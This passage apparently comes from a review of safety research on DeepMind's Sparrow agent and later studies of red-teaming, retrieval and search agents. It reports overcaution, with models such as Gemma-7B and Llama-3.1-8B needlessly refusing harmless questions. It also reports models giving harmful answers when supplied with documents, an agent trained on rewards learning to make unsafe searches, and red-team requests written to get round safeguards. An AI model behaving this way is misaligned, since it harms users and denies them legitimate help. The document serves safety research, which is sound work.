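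The dilution can't have been disastrous in practice, since Sparrow reached a violation rate of 8% with this formula. Training makes rule-breaking candidates less common before reranking begins, and people don't always prefer the candidate that breaks a rule. The formula works worst when the rule-breaking answer is also the more satisfying one, which is likely with requests for advice.

### Preference pulls against the rules

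An agent could avoid every violation by answering "I can't answer that" to everything, so the researchers also measured how much people liked each version's answers. Raters saw three answers to a factual question and picked the best. One came from the version under test, one from prompted Chinchilla with a search on every turn, and one from prompted Chinchilla without search. If all three were equally good, each would win a third of the time. The researchers used three answers instead of two because raters comparing two might have always chosen the one with evidence, or always the one without, and not read either carefully.

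The version with reinforcement learning and a choice of eight answers did best on both measures of all those tested, so Sparrow did not achieve its low violation rate by becoming useless. But the 200 messages in the preference test were ordinary requests for information, which seldom touch on anything the rules cover. An agent could do well on them and still refuse to explain what a bond is because the question resembles a request for financial advice. Measuring such overcaution would require harmless questions that resemble requests to break a rule.

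Pleasing people and following rules can conflict. In a further experiment, Glaese and colleagues trained several versions of Chinchilla by reinforcement learning, with evidence and reranking switched off to isolate the effects of the rewards and the practice conversations. When the reward came only from the preference model, people liked the answers much more than prompted Chinchilla's, but the violation rate went up. Adding either hostile practice conversations or the rule reward lowered it. The version with both had the lowest violation rate, and people still clearly preferred its answers to prompted Chinchilla's.

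Preference training made things worse, which isn't surprising. A tip about a particular share is more satisfying than a refusal, and many of the people who supplied the preference ratings had never done the probing task. The researchers suspect that these raters sometimes chose replies without realising they broke a rule. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had reported a similar tension between helpfulness and harmlessness earlier in 2022.

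The rule reward and the hostile training conversations probably help for different reasons. A rule reward can only correct violations that occur during training, and an agent trained on factual questions will seldom insult anyone. Hostile conversations provoke more violations for the reward to correct. They may also help without a rule reward, if raters dislike some of the replies that hostile users provoke, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

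The developer chooses how much appeal to give up for safety when setting the rewards, and in Sparrow this tradeoff is fixed during training. Glaese and colleagues would rather be able to adjust it after training, so that one agent could be stricter in some settings than in others.

### Many narrow rules or one broad one

Writing separate rules takes more work than asking testers to look for anything harmful. LaMDA's developers also had raters judge responses against separate rules, but didn't use the labels for each rule to reduce or measure violations. To find out whether separate rules are worth the extra work, Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow's rules against harm with a single general rule, which forbade any statement that could be considered harmful to the user or anyone else.

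The researchers collected 1,078 conversations with prompted Chinchilla. In 538 of them, the tester tried to make it break one specific rule. In the other 540, the tester targeted the general rule, and the tester's instructions listed the specific rules as examples. To produce enough violations to study, the researchers gave Chinchilla a less safe set of instructions in some conversations. New raters then judged every conversation against every rule, including the general one. Two people judged each combination of conversation and rule, and no one judged more than five rules for the same conversation.

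Testers assigned a specific rule were more likely to get Sparrow to break it than testers assigned the general rule about harm. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which testers looking for "harm" seldom thought to ask for, even though the rule against it was on the list they were shown. A developer who needs more examples of one rule being broken can therefore get them by assigning that rule to testers.

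Raters also agreed more often about specific rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read on the same scale as Cohen's kappa:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

To compare the specific rules with the general one, the researchers counted a conversation as harmful if it broke any specific rule. Alpha was 0.53 for that judgement (95% interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46). Raters using the specific rules disagreed roughly half as often as chance would predict, and those using the general rule nearly two thirds as often. The specific rules clearly improved agreement, but two careful people would still judge many conversations differently.

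Better labels should make a better classifier. To test this, the researchers trained two classifiers on the same conversations. One learned to judge each rule separately, and its score for a conversation was the highest probability it gave to any violation. The other learned only whether a conversation was safe. The researchers compared them by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random conversation that broke a rule than to a random one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

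| Share of the training data used | Classifier that reads each rule | General safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that is given the text of each rule did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. Needing less data is valuable when the data consist of insults and threats that someone has to read. But using 70% of the 538 conversations for training leaves only about 160 for testing, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Some of the gain may also come from the classifiers' different designs instead of from the finer labels. Having the rule's text lets the rule classifier draw on Chinchilla's earlier training on words such as "threatening", and the general classifier has no equivalent.

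Broad probing does have one advantage, since it can find harms that nobody has written a rule for. Testers given the general rule found such harms in at least 19 conversations, roughly one in thirty. All of these harms involved misinformation or information hazards, which arise when a model reveals or infers something sensitive. A developer could use broad probing to find such gaps, write a rule for each, and then use narrow probing to collect examples.

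However, no list of rules will be complete. A critic named Zuccarelli told VentureBeat that a rule written by a person or a group may be right in most cases but miss rare and sensitive ones, and that he would prefer a system that learns its rules and adjusts them over time. Sparrow already does a little of this, because its rule model learns from testers' verdicts how people interpret each rule, but it can't learn that something is wrong if no rule mentions it.

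### Five rules that did not improve

Sparrow resisted attack better than the baselines on most of the 18 rules. On five of them, training didn't help. These were the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, insults and microaggressions (small slights against a group, which the speaker may not intend). Glaese and colleagues suggest three causes:

- They had collected less data for some rules, including all five of these, out of concern for the well-being of the people doing the work.
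- Sparrow often found web pages that made a forbidden answer look convincing. This happened with medical and financial questions, and even with stereotypes, since the researchers had not blocked discussion forums.
- The preference raters who had never done the probing task may have rewarded violations.

The researchers did not test these causes separately, but the shortage of data fits the pattern best. If raters didn't know the rules, all 18 would be affected, not just these five. Convincing web pages can't be the whole explanation either. The researchers give financial topics as an example, but financial advice isn't among the five rules, and insults don't require a source.

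Collecting more data would mean asking more people to provoke abuse and read it. The rule model reduces the amount of data needed, and hostile questions generated by Chinchilla can replace some of those written by people. People still have to judge enough of the replies to keep the rule model accurate.

Because of these differences, the overall 8% could be a poor guide to any particular rule. Suppose, for example, that testers attacked all the rules equally often, and that they succeeded 3% of the time on 13 rules and 21% of the time on the other five. The average would be

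(13 × 3% + 5 × 21%) / 18 = 8%

A developer planning to offer Sparrow to patients would care about the second number.

### How to read the 8%

The 8% is a rate per conversation, and someone who fails can start again. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, then

chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

For prompted Chinchilla, with a rate between 20% and 24%, the same calculation gives 89% to 94%. Training therefore makes it harder for an attacker to elicit a rule violation, but someone who spent an afternoon trying would probably still succeed.

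Attempts are not independent, because some rules are easier to break than others and a trick that works once often works again. In the invented example with uneven rules, ten attempts would succeed at least once 26% of the time against a strong rule and 91% of the time against a weak one. Averaged over all 18 rules, the figure is 44%, below the 57% estimate. But an attacker who can choose which rule to target will choose a weak one, so 57% is far too low for that case.

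The testers were paid participants, not specialists in breaking language models. Specialists would presumably succeed more often and share their methods with one another. The test gives a reasonable idea of what a determined member of the public could do in 2022 with one conversation and no special knowledge.

The testers also marked their own attempts, which could bias the rate in either direction. Someone trying to provoke an insult may be too quick to count a reply as one. But people also miss violations, as the researchers found when they discussed one of these conversations. A user trying to trick Sparrow asked for help finding a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love, and that the user was looking for a man and it was clearly not male. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A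 second pointed out that it hadn't, since the user had asked for a boyfriend, and the first agreed. Then a third noticed that "clearly not a male" suggests that Sparrow has some other gender.

They concluded that Sparrow had kept the rule they began with but might have broken a different one. A tester working alone could easily have made the first researcher's mistake and recorded a violation. Even a tester who judged correctly would have recorded a success for Sparrow, because the 8% includes only violations of the targeted rule. For example, if Sparrow insults a user instead of giving the financial advice they asked for, the response counts as following the rule against financial advice.

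Glaese and colleagues think subtle cases like this one need a multi-step discussion, and that dialogue agents could eventually supply some of the corrections their colleagues supplied here. In Sparrow's main test, only one person judged each conversation. They had other people judge the conversations again only to compare specific rules with general ones.

### Bias that a single conversation doesn't reveal

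Even a perfect tester would miss some harms, because they are visible only when many replies are examined together. Sparrow may follow its rule about stereotypes by never saying that women make bad scientists, but still rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists.

To look for such patterns, Glaese and colleagues used sets of questions that have one answer in line with a stereotype and one that goes against it. On Winogender, which tests whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people's occupations, the bias score is

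*s* = 2 × (share of answers in line with the stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means an even balance, and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. Prompted Chinchilla scored 0.06 and the version with reinforcement learning scored 0.10, a slight rise from 53% to 55% of answers following the stereotype.

The change was clearer on BBQ, a collection of short stories with questions about the people in them. Some of the stories don't contain the answer, so the right reply is "I don't know". For these, the researchers used a version of the score that gives credit for declining to answer. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on average and in 10 of 11 categories, with larger effects for age, disability and physical appearance. Much of the rise seems to have come from the trained model saying "I don't know" less often. When it guessed, it tended to guess in line with the stereotype.

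Training had a similar side effect on GopherCite, which almost never avoided a question on TruthfulQA. People who compare replies tend to prefer one that answers the question, so an agent trained on their choices can become less likely to say that it doesn't know. Sparrow's testers could not have detected this by trying to make the agent break one rule in one conversation.

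## Later human testing, and what searching does to rule-following

Later researchers changed nearly every part of the test that gave Sparrow its 8% violation rate, so their rates measure different things. Some also gave the same model the same harmful requests with and without retrieved documents, a comparison the Sparrow study lacks.

### Human testing after Sparrow

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), published in the same year as Sparrow, describes 38,961 attacks on language models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and adversarial probing is one form of it. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types: a plain language model, one with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that used a form of reranking, and one trained with RLHF. Larger RLHF models were harder to break than smaller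 ones, but size made little difference to the other three types. We therefore can't infer from Sparrow's 8% how a larger or smaller agent would do, even with similar training.

The chance that a tester gets a violation also depends on how many replies the tester sees. Glaese and colleagues report that when Anthropic collected attacks on an earlier assistant, testers saw two possible replies at each turn and continued with the worse one. Suppose that any single reply has a 2% chance of breaking a rule. Over five turns with the same model, a tester who sees one reply per turn has about a 10% chance of getting a violation, and a tester who sees two has about an 18% chance.

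*STAR* (2024), led by Laura Weidinger, who had also worked on Sparrow, notes that red teamers still had no agreed best practice, which makes their results hard to compare. Like Sparrow, it gives each tester a narrow target, but it generates the instructions from a set of parameters. For instance, a developer could combine a rule against stereotypes with each of several groups of people, covering combinations that testers would rarely think of themselves.

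STAR also matches annotators to tasks by expertise and demographic group, and adds an arbitration step that uses the annotators' own reasoning. Arbitration provides some of the discussion that Sparrow's researchers thought subtle cases need. It could raise or lower a violation rate, since it can clear a reply that a tester marked as a violation or catch a violation that a tester missed.

### Why later rates can't be compared with 8%

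In many newer studies, researchers replace human testers with a fixed list of harmful requests and have another language model judge the model's reply to each one. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, used 5,592 questions. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) used 1,732 requests, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used 346.

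| | Who attacks | Attempts | Who judges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaese and colleagues | Paid participants, one rule each | One conversation | The same participant | 8% for Sparrow |
| An and colleagues | Fixed questions | One question | A safety classifier | 0.3% to 38.5% across 11 models, without documents |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fixed requests, some written to get round safeguards | One request | A general language model | 1.9% to 87.0% across four models and three lists, without search |
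| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Fixed questions | One question | Two out of three safety classifiers | 17% on average, with and without documents |

The choice of requests can change the rate of unsafe replies more than the choice of model does. Zhan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, without search. It gave unsafe replies to 14.3% of plainly worded harmful instructions and 81.7% of requests written to get round safeguards, as rated by the same judge.

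The share of replies flagged also depends on which classifier judges them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three safety classifiers score the same replies to questions about fraud. Two flagged 14.8% and 16.2% of the replies, while the third, Google's ShieldGemma, flagged 0.2%. ShieldGemma's policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, so it had no rule against fraud. Many of Sparrow's rules, such as those against posing as a person, likewise have no counterpart in the newer lists.

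A fixed list also doesn't allow for rephrasing a question after a refusal, which Sparrow's testers could do. But it lets researchers give a model exactly the same request with and without sources, which isn't possible with a pair of human conversations.

### Adding documents to a harmful question

Glaese and colleagues suspected, but didn't test, that convincing web pages on subjects such as medicine and finance led Sparrow to break some of its rules. A passage could give the model material for a forbidden answer, or the preference model could pick that answer from the eight candidates because it came with clear evidence. Later studies test only the first possibility, since their models don't rerank candidate answers.

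An and colleagues put their questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. In the second case, they told the models to use only those paragraphs. Eight models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the documents. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Letting the models also use their own knowledge made almost no difference.

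Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so the researchers had two language models check the paragraphs. For 94.7% of the questions, these checkers found no harmful answer in any of the five paragraphs. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
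| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Harmful documents had the stronger effect, but they were rare. If harmless documents had changed nothing, the overall rate for Llama-3-8B would have been about

0.947 × 0.3% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 2.0%

The actual rate was 9.2%, so most of the rise came from questions whose documents looked harmless.

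The checkers may have missed some harmful documents, because the researchers counted a document as harmful only if both checkers agreed. Suppose that a share *x* of the supposedly harmless sets were really harmful and had the same effect as the ones the checkers caught. To explain the whole rise, *x* would have to satisfy

0.3 + (31.5 − 0.3)*x* = 7.9

which gives about 24%. An and colleagues read a sample of documents themselves and thought the labels were good, so an error rate that high seems unlikely. A more serious weakness is that the instructions changed along with the documents. Some of the rise could come from telling a model to answer from documents, whatever the documents contain.

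The results by subject come closest to testing the idea about Sparrow. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them, and the rate rose in every category. Without documents, it did worst on malware, unauthorised legal advice and tailored financial advice. So retrieval made the model more likely to give the kind of financial advice that Sparrow's rules forbid. But it also made unsafe answers more likely on subjects such as adult content and political campaigning, so the cause can't be limited to topics where the web is full of plausible advice.

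However, An and colleagues also found that automated attacks that had succeeded against models without documents were less effective once the models had documents to read.

### Agents that search for themselves

An and colleagues' software retrieved documents for every question. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents that decide whether to search, with either Wikipedia or the open web as the source. They built the agents from four small open models and GPT-4o-mini, and measured how often each one refused.

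The table shows refusals by one of the two web-searching agents tested, on one of the two sets of harmful requests. In the last column, the agent was also instructed to consider ethical and safety concerns before searching and again before answering.

| Model | No search | Web search | Web search with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 61% | 82% |
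| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 57% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 47% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| Average | 84% | 60% | 75% |

Each model's figures have 95% margins of 6 to 12 points, so the drop for GPT-4o-mini is at the edge of what chance could produce, while the drops for the other models are clearer. The replies also became less safe, with their average score on a five-point safety scale falling from about 4.5 without search to 3.8 with it. Refusal rates alone would not show this, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a harmless reply.

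Glaese and colleagues had the same suspicion about stereotyped opinions on web forums. Yu and colleagues tested their agents on BBQ, the bias test that DeepMind had also used on Sparrow. On a five-point scale where lower scores mean more stereotyped answers, the average fell from 4.4 without search to 3.0 with web search. This fits the suspicion about forums, although search results from Wikipedia also lowered the scores.

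Searching still made the agents more useful. On factual questions about Wikipedia's contents, the Llama agent's answers scored 2.95 out of 5 with search, up from 2.15 without it. A developer who removes search to avoid the safety problem would also lose this benefit.

The way a developer trains an agent to search can make the problem worse. Zhan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in four setups, with documents from Wikipedia.

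| Arrangement | Unsafe replies to plain harmful requests | Trivia questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Software always retrieves documents | 51.0% | 48.8% |
| Agent chooses whether to search | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Agent chooses, after reinforcement learning for correct answers | 36.3% | 54.9% |

The agent that could choose whether to search did less harm than the one that always received documents, because it sometimes didn't search. Reinforcement learning then taught it to search more often, including with queries that a judge considered unsafe. The reward didn't account for harmful requests, so the agent became more accurate but less safe.

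The effect didn't appear in every model. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave unsafe replies to 8.8% of the same requests without search and 7.9% when it could choose to search. But Yu and colleagues found a loss of safety in Gemma models as large as 27 billion parameters. Most of the models in these comparisons are small, and none was among the strongest available in October 2026, so the size of the effect in current agents could be quite different.

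### Is the cause what the documents contain?

To separate the possible causes, Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves. They generated harmful questions from Wikipedia articles and tested five open models under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents on safe subjects such as gardening. The table gives the share of replies that contained the correct answer to the harmful question.

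| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave the answer far more often when a document contained it. With random documents they almost never did, which rules out the popular explanation that any long input weakens a model's safety training. But the models often declined because the documents didn't contain the information, without objecting to the request, so the low figures in the last column don't show that they had become more principled.

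With documents on the same topic, three of the models gave the harmful answer less often than with no documents, and the small rises for Phi and Qwen could be chance. These results depend on whether replies contained the expected answer. When the three safety classifiers judged whether replies were harmful instead, Qwen stood out as less safe with these documents than with none. In one case it wrote that the documents lacked the information, then gave harmful instructions from memory.

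This seems to conflict with An and colleagues' finding that harmless documents made most models less safe. The difference may be due to the questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser often asked for a specific detail from a particular article, so a model without that article had an obvious reason to say it couldn't answer. Many of An and colleagues' requests were broader, so a related document could still be useful. The models they tested sometimes used harmless material for harmful purposes. For example, one used a document about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial.

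Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out medical and legal advice because whether it is harmful depends heavily on context. Their experiment therefore can't show whether convincing pages led Sparrow to break its rules on such advice. It makes the idea more plausible, though, because a page containing the forbidden answer had a large effect on every model they tested.

### Is the cause the task?

A model might also read a request differently when its task is to search and summarise. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly involves questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that instructions to retrieve and answer can outweigh instructions about safety. They found that a single document was enough to lower refusals in a Llama agent, and that more documents or more accurate searching changed little. (An and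 colleagues, by contrast, found that more documents tended to make models less safe.)

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Models with access to tools still represented internally whether a request was harmful, but they turned that information into refusals differently. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it, so retrieved documents can't have caused that part of the change. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) measures internal activity associated with refusal to study the newer question of which parts of an agent's instructions matter most.

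Both explanations can be true. A model that treats a request as a search task may be more willing to answer, and a document containing the answer then makes the reply more harmful. The evidence for the documents' effect is stronger, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser changed only the documents and saw a large effect in all five models. The evidence for the task's effect comes from differences that vary more between models, or from internal measurements that are harder to relate to ordinary conversations.

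### The decision to fetch a page

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether models would fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. They gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page, and for comparison asked the models to summarise the same pages. The models fetched 95% to 100% of the pages for the summaries, but between 8% and 90% for the harmful requests. Three closed models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) fetched 93% to 99% for the summaries and 21% to 44% for the harmful requests. So the models took the purpose of a request into account, though not reliably.

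The total share of harmful replies depends on what happens after either decision:

P(harm) = P(fetch) × P(harm | fetch) + P(no fetch) × P(harm | no fetch)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the total rate of harmful replies is 0.703 × 0.601 + 0.297 × 0 ≈ 42%, so every harmful reply followed a fetch. But an agent can also break its rules without searching. A version of Mistral-7B fetched only 7.8% of the pages, the lowest share of the seven, but it gave harmful answers from memory in 64.5% of the other cases, and its total was 67%.

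On average, 74.5% of replies after a fetch were harmful. That figure is higher than ordinary searching would produce, because Nawal and colleagues used the most enabling page for each request. The pages came from a collection described in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), which grades pages on five levels from opposing a harmful act to enabling it. The average doesn't show that fetching caused the harmful replies, since a model willing to help may be more likely both to fetch a page and to give a harmful answer.

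When a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal about a third of the time. The tool could only read pages, so fetching one did little damage by itself. But an agent with a tool that sends messages or makes payments could break a rule by using it and still write a reply that a rater would mark as safe.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to be careful. In Yu and colleagues' web-search test, safety instructions raised the average refusal rate from 60% to 75%, reversing a little under two thirds of the drop caused by search. Yu and colleagues say that only a Qwen agent on BBQ recovered fully, but their figures in the table above show that a Llama agent did too. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, adding a safety warning, a stricter description of the tool, or both reduced fetching for harmful requests by 14.2 points on average. With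 both in place, models still fetched pages for 6% to 72% of those requests.

Yu and colleagues tested Llama on 250 harmless requests and found no significant difference in safety scores with and without web search. They measured harmfulness and tested search without the safety instructions, so the result doesn't show how many legitimate questions those instructions would make an agent refuse.

Zhan and colleagues tried blocking unsafe searches and removing unsafe documents, then trained an agent to avoid them. For each harmful request in training, leaving out a small adjustment for formatting,

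reward = 0.5 × [*s* + 0.01 × (*v*₁ + 0.9*v*₂ + 0.81*v*₃)]

Here *s* is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful the answer is. Each *v* is 1 for a safe search query and −3.5 for an unsafe one, for up to three queries. The agent receives each *v* when it writes that query, so it can learn that a search was unsafe even if the final answer was safe. During the same training, it also earned rewards for answering ordinary questions correctly.

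| Qwen2.5-7B agent | Unsafe replies to plain harmful requests | Unsafe replies to requests written to get round safeguards | Trivia questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correct answers | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| The same, with unsafe searches blocked | 31.1% | 84.7% | 54.6% |
| The same, with unsafe documents removed | 35.2% | 85.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained for correct and safe answers | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |

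Filtering barely helped, which fits the finding that models can give harmful answers even when given harmless documents. Training worked far better and did not reduce trivia accuracy. Removing the reward for safe queries raised the rate of unsafe replies to plain harmful requests from 0.2% to 5.8%. The method was less effective for a model with 3 billion parameters, which still gave unsafe replies to 48.9% of the requests written to get around safeguards.

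These results may look somewhat better than they should, because the same language model judged replies in training and in the test, so the agent could have learned to satisfy that judge. The agent also searched in response to only 4.9% of plain harmful requests, down from 68.6%. Trivia questions, like those in Sparrow's preference test, rarely resemble anything a safety rule forbids, so they can't reveal needless refusals.

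An and colleagues found this sort of problem in Gemma-7B, which gave few unsafe answers with documents but also declined 22.2% of a sample of ordinary Google questions that Wikipedia could answer. They concluded that it was bad at using documents and only appeared safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave even fewer unsafe answers and declined 3.8% of the ordinary questions, so a model can follow rules while reading sources without refusing a large share of legitimate requests.

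Retrieved text can directly cause needless refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with sets of three, five or seven passages, most of which included harmful text. For example, a question about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain came with a passage about a fake medical certificate. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7%. Llama's refusals became more common as the number of harmful passages increased, and it refused chemical questions most often, followed by medical and legal ones.

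So a search result can make an agent more likely to break a rule or to apply it where it doesn't belong. The 53.4% is probably much higher than the rate users would encounter, because the researchers deliberately added the harmful passages. In An and colleagues' Wikipedia searches, only 5.3% of document sets contained a harmful answer, even though every question was harmful.

Maskey and colleagues reduced these refusals by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote. They calculated the average difference between its activity when it answered a harmless question and when it needlessly refused one, then added a multiple of that difference at one layer of the network. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen. The researchers chose the layer and the multiple using part of the test set, which may have improved the result a little.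 They say the method preserves legitimate refusals, but their main results cover only harmless questions, on which a model that never refused anything would do just as well.
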